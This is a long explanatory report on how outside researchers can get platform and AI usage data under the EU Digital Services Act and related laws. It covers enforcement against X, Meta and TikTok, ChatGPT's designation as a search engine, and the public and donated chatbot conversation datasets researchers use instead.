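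NetLab UFRJ's *Social Media Data Transparency Index* (Santini, Leal and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 services in the EU, the UK and Brazil out of 100 for how open their data is to outsiders. For users' public posts, only YouTube and Bluesky reached the top band, and Bluesky is too small for Article 40 to apply to it. Facebook and Instagram were in the lowest band above zero in all three places, including Brazil, which has no comparable law. The index penalises any tool that keeps data inside a controlled environment, which lowers Meta's scores even though this is sometimes a reasonable precaution. Snapchat and Pinterest have less excuse, because they fall under Article 40 but offered no working tool for studying posts, only a way to submit a request.

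### The fine on X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. This was the Commission's first penalty under the DSA. Much of the reasoning is public because the US House Judiciary Committee obtained the decision under subpoena and published a partly redacted copy in January 2026.

For the first five months of the obligation, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. It later named three employees who worked on applications part-time. They often asked an applicant for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. X repeatedly took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks.

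X also read the law very narrowly. Suppose a US researcher wants to collect posts about elections in several countries, some of them in the EU, to study how foreign propaganda campaigns work. In Marsh and Seiling's reconstruction of its position, X would reject the researcher for being outside the EU. X would also object that the project studied how people misused X instead of how X worked, and that some of the posts had nothing to do with the EU. The Commission rejected all three arguments. Researchers can work anywhere, and they may study content from outside the EU if it helps them understand a risk inside it.

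X rejected applicants outside the EU, citing data protection, but it sold the same data to anyone as its "Pro" package and steered rejected applicants towards its paid options. The Commission decided that a platform breaks the law if it charges researchers for public data without offering an alternative, or if its contract forbids eligible researchers to scrape that data. The Commission sided with X only on how long it granted access.

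X appealed on 20 February 2026, calling the investigation "incomplete and superficial". It also had to propose remedies. Its plan promised free access, faster screening and new terms that no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. A board of the national coordinators judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its weak audit, according to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). The Commission still accepted the plan in July, after clarifying several points. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit.

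Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that the plan promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining "appropriate". X could also drop its contractual ban on scraping and still block scrapers technically. They want the auditor to compare the data researchers receive with the posts users see. Checking only that X has an application form and a fee waiver would reveal little about either problem.

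### The Berlin cases

While the Commission was investigating, the Berlin non-profit Democracy Reporting International (DRI) took X to court. DRI, which studies political debate online, had asked for data in April 2024 to study the coming German election, and X refused in November. DRI sued on 4 February 2025, together with the Society for Civil Rights, a group that brings strategic lawsuits. Less than 72 hours later, the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide the data, Euronews (2025) reported.

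After hearing both sides, the court lifted its order, so X never had to hand over the data, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. The court lifted the order because DRI had waited too long to sue, not because it found that X had been right to refuse. German courts grant urgent orders only to people who act quickly, usually within one or two months, and DRI had taken more than two.

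DRI applied again to study Hungary's 2026 election, this time giving X strict deadlines, and sued as soon as X refused. A different judge at the same court ruled that the case belonged in Ireland, where X has its EU base. On 17 February 2026 Berlin's Higher Regional Court overturned that ruling and ordered X to give DRI access through its API until 30 June, with no limit on the volume of data.

*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) gives the claimants' account of X's defence. X argued that only individuals could be researchers, that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims, and that its data protection plans were inadequate. The court noted that the law does not restrict research to individuals and that X had not identified any specific fault in the plans. It also found DRI's request proportionate because it covered only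 public posts from about three months on either side of the election.

Hausfeld, the law firm that represented DRI, writes in *Data access under the DSA* that the judgment is final and confirms researchers' individual right to public data, which they can enforce without waiting for the Commission. The judgment also lets researchers in Germany sue at home, which matters because litigation in Ireland is expensive and a losing party can face a large bill. But other German courts do not have to follow the ruling, and courts elsewhere in the EU may disagree with it. DRI's Duncan Allen told WIRED that the organisation has to weigh whether a lawsuit is worth the cost each time it applies. Court orders also suit election research better than most other research, because an approaching vote makes it easy to show urgency.

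### Meta, TikTok and the missing posts

On 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also failing to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It suspected that their procedures and tools were burdensome and left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

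RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules* reported that Meta denied breaking the law. Meta calls the Content Library its most comprehensive research tool to date. TikTok says that its tools comply, that over 1,500 research teams have used them, and that its daily quota lets a team collect up to 100,000 records of videos and comments. It has also asked for clearer guidance.

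Both companies' numbers cover how many people have access and how much they can download, but the Commission was also concerned about what the tools leave out. To measure these omissions, Bekavac and Palmieri ran test accounts during the 2024 US election and the 2025 German election and recorded every post that appeared on the accounts' Instagram Explore pages and TikTok For You feeds. They then requested the same posts through the official research tools.

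On Instagram, 49.35 percent of the posts were unavailable because they came from accounts with too few followers. On TikTok, between 17.7 and 23.3 percent became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts, and some of the missing posts had millions of views. The official tools also took up to four days to add new material, so they never captured Stories and live streams that disappear after 24 hours.

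The exact percentages depend on what the test accounts saw, which may differ from an ordinary user's feed. But the gaps are too large to dismiss, and they support the Commission's complaint about partial data. They also make results hard to check. A second team rebuilding a TikTok dataset a month later might be missing a fifth of the posts, including many of the most useful ones for studying illegal content or election interference. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure the loss only because they had collected the posts themselves.

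More than a year later, neither case appears to have produced a final decision on researcher access. The Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding on 30 November 2026, but they concern how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). TikTok received another preliminary finding, about its recommender system, on 6 November. It was the fifth against the company, and none has yet had far-reaching consequences, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026).

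### Non-public data: 49 applications and no approvals

By 19 May 2026, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications for non-public data, according to the European Commission. Most concerned social media, and common topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Neither the Commission nor Coimisiún na Meán seems to have published a breakdown by outcome, so some of the figures below are minimum counts based on individual reports.

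| Stage | Latest known figure |
| --- | --- |
| Filed, all EU countries | 49 by 19 May 2026 |
| Forwarded to Ireland | At least 1 |
| Rejected | At least 1 |
| Approved | 0 by 16 September 2026 |
| Data delivered | 0 by 16 September 2026 |

In mid-2026 the law firm Matheson wrote that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet used its power to demand data for researchers. Matheson knew of one reported rejection. The September figure comes from a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises the talk. Weller said coordinators ask researchers several rounds of questions before they even consider approval. By the time of her talk, even an application filed on the day of the Commission's count had been open for about 80 working days, the normal limit for a decision.

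Therefore, no study published by mid-September could have used data obtained through paragraph 4. One is very unlikely to have appeared since, because a team approved the next day would have had less than three months to get the data, analyse it and publish.

Goanta and Iamnitchi described the known rejection. Their team wanted to know how influencers and live streamers had made money from political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election, whose first round a court annulled. They asked for posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably return, data on posts that users had reported, and the company's internal moderation guidelines. Coimisiún na Meán rejected the request, although WIRED blamed TikTok.

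The application failed five of the seven tests. Besides the problem with proof of their university posts, the researchers had not said enough about their commercial independence, their data security, why they needed this data for this period, and what they would publish. The application apparently passed the tests on funding and research purpose, so the vague legal concept of systemic risk, which many researchers had worried about, was not the obstacle. Two of the applicants had experience from a pilot of the procedure at the European Research Council. But the group applied on the first day, and Coimisiún na Meán did not publish its guidance for applicants until February 2026, the month it rejected them.

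### The Irish survey

Coimisiún na Meán had expected many more applications. From March to May 2025, it surveyed researchers online about their plans for requesting data and what might stop them. Of the 116 respondents, 89 percent expected to apply. The 103 who planned to apply within a year expected to file 602 applications in total, including 448 in the first six months. The EU's coordinators received 49 in nearly seven months, about a ninth of the number forecast for the first six.

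The survey was a poor basis for a forecast, and the regulator cautioned that it was not a formal scientific study. Recipients passed it on through research networks, so it mostly reached people who already cared about platform data. Of the respondents, 28 percent came from Ireland. The survey also closed about two months before the Commission adopted the delegated act, so respondents had to guess how demanding the procedure would be.

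Some of them were wrong about how they would receive data. When asked, 67 percent expected an API, 61 percent a secure transfer to their organisation's servers, and 33 percent a secure environment run by the platform. Yet more than half planned to request records on individual users with names replaced by codes, and these may be too sensitive to leave a secure environment.

The number of applications may be low for reasons other than a loss of interest. Some researchers may have waited for guidance or for someone else to succeed, and Goanta and Iamnitchi advised colleagues not to apply until they were thoroughly prepared.

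### What holds applicants back

Applicants have to specify data that only the company has seen, which *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes as a standoff. They may fail the test of necessity and proportionality if they ask for too much, or miss the records they need if they ask for too little. *Seeing in the dark* argues that the law should be read broadly for this reason. But a coordinator can't approve a request for everything, because the records describe people who have not agreed to take part.

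The companies' data catalogues should make the choice easier, but Weller called them underdeveloped and highly superficial. Scraping can reveal some of what they omit. Bekavac and Palmieri found that TikTok's website sends a browser 186 pieces of information, but the research tool provides only 32 of them. Across TikTok and Instagram, much of the missing information was the companies' own labels, such as those marking a post for moderation or reduced reach. A team that finds such a label in its own browser knows the company holds it and can ask for the label's history in an application for non-public data.

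Funding was the most common concern in the Coimisiún na Meán survey. Fifty-eight percent of respondents named secure funding as a barrier, and only 16 percent had full funding for their planned applications. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that researchers often need access to data before they can win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the months of work a data access application takes. The problem is worst for early-career researchers and those outside large institutions.

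Universities' existing support may not be enough either. In the survey, 74 percent of respondents said their organisation had legal or contractual services. But Goanta and Iamnitchi found that an application also needs data protection, security and data management staff, all of whom have to learn how Article 40 works. The lawyers may need to understand Irish administrative law and a platform's confidentiality agreement. If the team spans two universities, the universities must also agree on security standards and who is liable if data leaks. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application really comes from an institution, even if it has a researcher's name on it.

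Applicants also depend heavily on one authority, Coimisiún na Meán in Dublin. When it published its survey, it was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, including the seven that researchers most wanted to study. A backlog there, or an unusually strict reading of the rules, therefore affects researchers across the EU. A single main decision-maker could eventually make decisions more consistent, but so far there are no approved applications for others to copy. The Berlin ruling doesn't let applicants bypass the regulator, because it concerned only public data.

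### Opposition in the United States

The House Judiciary Committee called the leaked X decision the EU's "full secret censorship decision", then published a 160-page report and held a hearing. In the report, the committee said the EU wanted X's "coveted" internal data, but the decision concerned posts that anyone could already see. Research on disinformation can be used to support demands to remove posts, so the law's critics have some reason to watch how others use that research. However, the part of the decision about researchers required X to let people study posts and did not require it to delete any.

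The campaign has also affected researchers personally. The committee published documents that named European disinformation researchers, some of them associated with DRI, and the US government has imposed sanctions on some people and organisations involved in enforcing the DSA, as Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report. In the Berlin case, X's lawyers argued that DRI's research was itself election interference. Even before this, in the spring of 2025, 43 percent of respondents to the Irish survey worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying these companies.

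## Does any law open AI usage logs to researchers?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that had previously included only Google Search and Bing. ChatGPT therefore falls under Article 40, which gives vetted researchers a right to request non-public data. No other law in force in the EU or the US seems to give outside researchers a right to AI usage logs. Article 40 may cover only some ChatGPT conversations, because the Commission designated the service as "ChatGPT" but relied on the number of people who use its search function.

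### When do the duties begin?

OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT search averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, three and a half times the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to September.

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the services four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December, which is probably the same deadline, since four months from 31 August is 31 December. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports the end of November, which would be only three months. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), a same-day summary of the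 Commission's statement, also gives the end of November, so an early version of the statement may have contained a mistake.

Researchers therefore can't yet use Article 40 to demand anything from OpenAI. OpenAI's EU company is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will decide on applications. If a team applies on the first working day of January 2027 and the regulator takes the full 80 working days it is normally allowed, the team will get its answer around the end of April.

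### What exactly did the Commission designate?

The Commission explained in two sentences, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, that ChatGPT responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The full decision was still unpublished two days later, when the media lawyer Tobias Mast commented on it in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026). It could stay unpublished for a long time. In July 2026, more than two years after designating the shopping site Temu, the Commission still listed that decision as unavailable.

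The main ambiguity is whether the Commission will apply the duties to ChatGPT's search features or to the whole service, as Marco Bassini of Tilburg University pointed out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*. The search function passed the user threshold, but the designation refers simply to ChatGPT. MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

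The user numbers don't settle this, because someone who searches the web through ChatGPT once a month counts as a search user even if their other fifty conversations that month don't involve a search. The share of conversations that involve a search could be much lower than the share of users who ever search. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) puts it at 46 percent of queries, but it cites a Forbes column about company culture, so it's unclear where the number comes from.

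### The functional argument

The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites, and that returns results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), published six months before the designation, argued that chatbots meet this definition because they look through relevant websites to answer a user's question. The definition doesn't require a list of links. The Commission had already put substance over form when it interpreted another term, "provider", in its decision against X. Mast also finds the classification defensible, partly because many people use ChatGPT as a search engine.

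Bassini objects that the DSA regulates intermediaries, which pass on content that other people made. ChatGPT writes its own text, so it may be closer to a publisher. This is a problem for some of the DSA's rules, but it's a weak reason to keep ChatGPT out of the search category, because Google Search now also puts AI-written summaries above its links and is still a search engine.

The argument so far covers only conversations in which ChatGPT searches the web. Lorente and Gardhouse, of the think tank The Future Society, extend it to answers ChatGPT gives without searching. They argue that training compresses much of the internet into the model's parameters, and that some research suggests models retrieve facts from those parameters in a way that resembles looking them up in an index. The user wants the same thing in either case. ChatGPT also starts searches automatically, so users may not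 know which kind of answer they are getting. Lorente and Gardhouse would therefore count all ChatGPT users as search users.

This extension fits the text poorly, because the definition requires searches of websites and a model that answers from its training alone doesn't search any. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a passage in the preamble to the EU's AI Act that treats chatbots as possible search engines "to the extent that" they search websites and use what they find. But that wording also limits the category to cases where chatbots do search. Mast likewise calls ChatGPT a kind of search engine only to the extent that it searches the web.

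### The case for a hybrid classification

The Commission called ChatGPT "hybrid" because it both chats and searches, but classified it only as a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse use the same word to argue that ChatGPT is partly a search engine and partly an online platform, the DSA's category for services such as Facebook.

A hosting service stores information that users provide, at the users' request. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT users implicitly request storage of their prompts, because ChatGPT stores them so that people can reopen and continue old conversations. Hacker and colleagues had argued in 2023 that generative models are not hosting services, because the model rather than the user produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users do provide the prompts.

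A hosting service must also spread users' information to the public to be an online platform. Private prompts don't meet this test, as Lorente and Gardhouse accept, but custom GPTs usually do. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and documents. If the creator makes one public, any registered user can find and use it.

The hybrid classification is more convincing for custom GPTs than for ordinary chats, but it currently gives researchers little help. The Commission hasn't designated ChatGPT as a platform, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether 45 million people in the EU use custom GPTs each month. Lorente and Gardhouse suggest that OpenAI should cover the platform-like features in its risk assessments anyway. If the Commission agreed, researchers could more easily argue that records of those features concern a systemic risk.

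### The narrower reading

On the narrower reading, the duties apply only when ChatGPT searches the web. The legal scholar Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press in October 2025 that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the strict sense (*EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*). He would also separate tools that only help people search from those that write elaborate answers based on a search, which might leave very little of ChatGPT covered.

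Earlier designations give the narrower reading some support. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking, not its private messages. According to PPC Land, the Commission designated WhatsApp for Channels, its public broadcast feature. An app can therefore be designated by name even if the rules don't cover all of it.

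ChatGPT is harder to divide than WhatsApp, where both users and the company can tell a channel from a private message. A ChatGPT user might ask what two candidates said about pensions, get an answer with links, and then ask, "So which of them would be better for me?" ChatGPT might answer the follow-up from the material it has already found, without running a new search. A researcher who studies elections would probably care most about that second answer, so a rule that released only the first would make little sense, although OpenAI could propose it.

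Vermeulen and Lemoine, who work at the consultancy AWO and had argued for designation since 2023, think the chat function may be one of the "related systems" whose risks the DSA requires OpenAI to assess along with those of its service. Vetted researchers can request data to study the same risks, so if the argument succeeds, they could request ordinary chats without having to show that answering from memory is a form of search. According to PPC Land, the Commission also gains powers to investigate "any related system", so its investigations could extend beyond search.

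This argument seems the most promising for researchers. The narrower reading best fits the definition of a search engine, but the risk assessments the law requires extend beyond the search engine itself. Nobody has tested the argument on a chatbot. The Irish regulator will probably have to take a position when it receives the first application for ChatGPT data, and OpenAI could contest that position.

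### Three conversations

The readings lead to different results for three ordinary uses of OpenAI's systems:

- A voter asks ChatGPT what happened in yesterday's election debate. It searches the web and answers with links to four news sites.
- A patient asks ChatGPT whether it's safe to stop taking an antidepressant suddenly. It answers from memory.
- A company's software sends a faulty payment script to an OpenAI model through the API and gets back a repaired version.

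| Could a vetted researcher seek the record? | News query with search | Health query without search | Coding task through the API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search features only | Yes | No | No |
| Search features and related systems | Yes | Probably | Very unlikely |
| Functional argument, including answers from memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hybrid of search engine and platform | Yes | Yes, if answers from memory count as search or OpenAI must also assess its platform features | No |

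The news query is the easy case. It falls under every reading except perhaps Barata's strictest version, and the DSA names elections and media pluralism as risks. A team could ask for the prompt, the pages ChatGPT retrieved, the links it displayed and the final answer. The team would still have to pass the usual tests and show that it needs individual conversations.

The legal dispute matters most for the health query. Public health and users' mental well-being are also on the DSA's list of risks, and a bad answer about medication can hurt someone whether or not ChatGPT searched the web first. If the DSA covers only the search function, researchers could study answers with links but not those without, and could not check which are more accurate. In an early application, a team could sensibly argue that it needs both kinds because ChatGPT itself selects which to give, and that selection is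 part of how the search function works.

Researchers almost certainly can't get the record of the API task. The Commission designated ChatGPT, not everything that runs on OpenAI's models, and businesses that use the API don't inherit the designation, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*. The API is a different product, though one could call it a related system because it may use the same model. If the company's programmer had pasted the same script into ChatGPT, the record would at least be part of the designated service. Researchers would still find it hard to describe the repair as a search, and they would need to connect it to a systemic risk, such as people using ChatGPT to write malicious software.

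These answers concern the route for vetted researchers. The route for public data offers much less because most ChatGPT conversations are private, though it might cover the public descriptions of custom GPTs. Users can share a conversation through a link, but when Lorente and Gardhouse wrote, ChatGPT had no public directory of such links, so researchers could not find them systematically.

### Which other chatbots does Article 40 reach?

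ChatGPT was the only standalone chatbot among the 28 services designated under the DSA by the end of August 2026. The Commission said in October 2025 that the DSA could also cover AI models built into an already designated service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. Researchers can therefore try to study some chatbots through the designated services that host them.

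Grok, the chatbot built into X, is the clearest example. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems in January 2026, using its powers over X. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, fall under the designation of Google Search, and AI answers inside Bing fall under Bing's. Meta's chatbot is available in Facebook and Instagram, both designated. It's also available in WhatsApp, but the case there is much weaker because a private chat with it has little to do with Channels.

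Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. They are probably describing an application still under review, because regulators had not approved anyone by mid-September.

Google's separate Gemini app and Anthropic's Claude aren't part of a designated service, so Article 40 doesn't cover conversations on them. It also doesn't cover conversations in Grok's own app, unless a researcher can show that the app is a related system of X. A European researcher could therefore have a legal claim to conversations with Grok on X but not to identical ones with Grok elsewhere.

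Mast expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with similar search functions once they pass the threshold, and Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* advises companies to prepare for this. But the threshold excludes small services, however risky they are. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* reports about 0.6 million monthly EU users for its chatbot, Duck.ai, just over 1 percent of the 45 million required. DuckDuckGo counts the chatbot separately from its search engine, so companies differ in how they separate chat from search.

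### Do AI laws help?

Several newer laws deal with AI directly, but they mostly require developers to inform the public or the authorities. None of those below gives outside researchers a right to see usage logs.

| Law | Main information it produces | Who gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, serious incident reports, logs of high-risk systems | Mainly regulators |
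| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | The public gets the frameworks, the state gets the reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | The public gets the frameworks, the state gets the reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Auditors examine the developer |
| Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (US bill) | Data for approved research projects | Approved researchers, but only from social media platforms |

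The AI Act comes closest to dealing with logs. It requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Regulators can demand these logs, but researchers can't. A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission can appoint independent experts, who might be academics, to evaluate a general-purpose model, but they would be answering the Commission's questions rather than their own.

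Mast suggests that the AI Act could address risks in the model while the DSA covers how people use the service built on it. This division would explain why the AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40. But it leaves researchers without a legal route to the logs of any service the DSA doesn't cover.

The three state laws focus on the largest developers and the most serious dangers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the frameworks and reporting deadlines in California and New York. If a developer discovers that someone used its model to help attack a power company, the state could learn of the attack from an incident report. A researcher would still need the usage log to find out how many other people had asked for similar help and how often the model refused. The public may not see the incident report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law.

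Illinois goes further by requiring audits, and is the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may need to see internal records that no researcher can get. But an audit checks whether a developer meets its obligations, and a developer could pass without anyone outside knowing how its AI answers users' health questions. The requirement also doesn't entitle anyone else to examine the records an auditor sees.

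The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which Congress has not passed, is the only one of these measures designed for researchers. It resembles the remedy that Nathaniel Persily came to favour after Social Science One. Under the version introduced in the US Senate in 2023, the National Science Foundation would review research proposals, and platforms would have to supply data to the projects it approved.

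Even if Congress passed the bill, it would probably not cover ChatGPT. The 2023 version applies to services that mainly let users interact with content from other users. Facebook and X fit this description, but a chatbot user is usually reading text the model wrote for them alone. The bill might give researchers access to Grok's public replies on X, as Article 40 might. Congress would have to change the bill's definition of a platform to include private conversations with chatbots.

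## What can outsiders learn about AI use without the provider's logs?

Nobody can yet use Article 40 to get ChatGPT conversations, and most other chatbots lie outside it. Outsiders who want to know how people use AI therefore rely on statistics that providers publish or on conversations they collect from users. The published statistics cover millions of conversations that only the provider can read. Outsiders can read the conversations they collect, but the users who take part may not be typical.

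### What the providers publish

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) was the first report in Anthropic's Economic Index. The company's researchers used Clio, a tool in which an AI model reads conversations and people see only grouped results. The model matched each Claude.ai conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database that describes what people in each occupation do. In September 2025, OpenAI staff and outside economists, including David Deming of Harvard, published a study of consumer ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* called it the largest to date. Microsoft researchers published a similar analysis of the company's Copilot chatbot that year.

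| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | Millions of Claude.ai conversations | Consumer ChatGPT messages, May 2024 to June 2025 | 200,000 Copilot conversations |
| Who set the questions | Company staff | Company staff and outside economists | Company staff |
| Left out | Employer accounts | Employer accounts | Copilot in Office and other products |
| What outsiders can download | Totals by task | Totals, through OpenAI Signals | Totals by task |

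OpenAI and Anthropic have since published some data on business use. Google has the largest sample. Its first report, in July 2026, drew on 15 million conversations from the Gemini app, its AI search mode and its API (Nordqvist, 2026, *What Google's new AI study tells us*). But Google did not release its figures for individual tasks, so outsiders can do less with its report than with the smaller studies.

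The reports describe different patterns of use. By mid-2025, more than 70 percent of consumer ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, up from 53 percent a year earlier, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Claude is used more for technical work, with computer and mathematical tasks making up 35 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, according to a comparison of provider reports in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

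Some of the differences come from how each company counts. OpenAI classified single messages, using up to ten earlier ones as context, while Anthropic classified whole conversations. Suppose someone spends 40 messages fixing a spreadsheet and then asks one question about a headache in a new chat. Spreadsheets would account for 40 of the 41 messages under OpenAI's method, but only one of the two conversations under Anthropic's. Microsoft also counted whole conversations but could split one between several tasks.

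OpenAI says of its public data programme, Signals, "We share patterns, not people." Publishing only totals protects users, but outsiders have to accept the company's categories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) that one category, practical guidance, covers both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. Outsiders can't separate the two using the totals. Anthropic went further in a 2026 pilot that let outside researchers study Claude conversations. The pilot produced papers such as *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026).

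### Free chatbots that publish their conversations

The best-known independent source is WildChat, from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. The institute put a free interface to ChatGPT's models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, and asked users for permission to collect their conversations. The first release had about 1.04 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). A later version has 4.7 million.

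LMSYS-Chat-1M also has a million conversations. They come from a demonstration site for Vicuna, a research model, and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare different models' answers. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) reports that the dataset covers 25 models and about 210,000 users, but that most of the conversations are with Vicuna because it was the site's default. The dataset is mainly a record of people trying out a research model in 2023, and many of them probably asked things they would not have asked an assistant they used every day.

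Other teams can download the conversations in these datasets and rerun an analysis, which makes results much easier to check. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied more than 500,000 English-language conversations from WildChat's first release and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including fan fiction and erotica. They published their labels and code, so anyone who doubts that figure can read the conversations they labelled as fiction.

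The number is weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general, though. A small group of very active users produced much of the fiction. One returned over several days with slightly different versions of the same story about a news editor called Meredith Lexington, and the sample contains more than 30 similar conversations. A free service that promises some anonymity is also an obvious place to request erotica.

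Repetition is an even bigger problem in the later version. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with about a million English conversations that were not in the first release. Removing frequently repeated queries left only a quarter of them. A team that skips this step could mistake one person's habit, or an automated script, for a common use of AI.

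The public version also leaves out 1.54 million conversations flagged as toxic, about a third of the full collection. This is a sensible precaution for a public download, but it removes many of the conversations a researcher would need to study how a chatbot responds to abuse or to requests for dangerous help.

WildChat's users also knew that researchers would see what they typed, so someone worried about a lump or a debt might have gone elsewhere. Another group of datasets avoids this problem by collecting conversations that people shared through public links, usually before any researcher was involved. *ShareChat* (2025) introduced one such dataset. *sharetrawl*, which extends it, had 244,484 conversations from nine platforms in September 2026 and keeps toxic replies. But people choose which conversations to share, and they probably share more funny or impressive ones than embarrassing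 ones. According to *sharetrawl*'s maintainer, public chat datasets also usually lag 6 to 12 months behind current use.

### Donated histories and panels

A more complete record comes from data donation, in which users obtain their own history from a service and give it to researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants requested their data under the GDPR's right of access, then uploaded their conversations for $5, with small extra payments for a survey and other files. The researchers didn't collect the file with names and contact details. Their dataset, InVivoGPT, contains 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026.

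Most of these conversations took place before the study, so participants could not have changed their behaviour in them for the researchers. People could still decline to take part, and those with the most to hide probably did. Participants also needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded casual users. Sixty-one percent of participants were men, half lived in the US, and 30 percent paid for ChatGPT.

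Karnam and colleagues compared their participants with WildChat users who met the same activity requirements. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users met them, since nearly 95 percent had just one conversation.

| | All WildChat users | 300 of the most active WildChat users | InVivoGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations per user | 1.8 | 418 | 461 |
| Turns per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
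| Days from first use to last | 2 | 333 | 714 |

Even among heavy users, the people who donated their ordinary ChatGPT histories had conversations more than twice as long as those on WildChat, counted in turns (one prompt and its answer). A study of how people come to trust a chatbot, or argue with it, could therefore reach badly wrong conclusions if it relied on WildChat alone.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used data donation to reach people whom Western studies miss. They paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a site for small online jobs. Two thirds were men, and many were students.

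The researchers also ran the companies' own classification methods on the donated conversations. Under Anthropic's labels for the purpose of a conversation, 55 to 64 percent of conversations in each country were personal, and coursework was about as common as work. Work therefore made up roughly a fifth, which is broadly consistent with OpenAI's finding that most ChatGPT use is not work. The match is encouraging but imprecise, because OpenAI counted messages rather than conversations and few of the donors had office jobs.

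The second step was to group the conversations by topic without using any company's categories. This revealed uses that OpenAI's categories had hidden, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. Outsiders can't regroup conversations this way when they have only a provider's published totals, however large the provider's sample.

Panels follow the same principle on a larger scale. The consultancy Stripe Partners used conversations from 2,626 US users whom the data company Measure Protocol had paid to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. These users wrote over 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025 (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026, *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*). The largest panel is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, with 73,852 people in the US who agreed to share a year of ChatGPT conversations. Its published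 figures cover 3.4 million conversations by adults.

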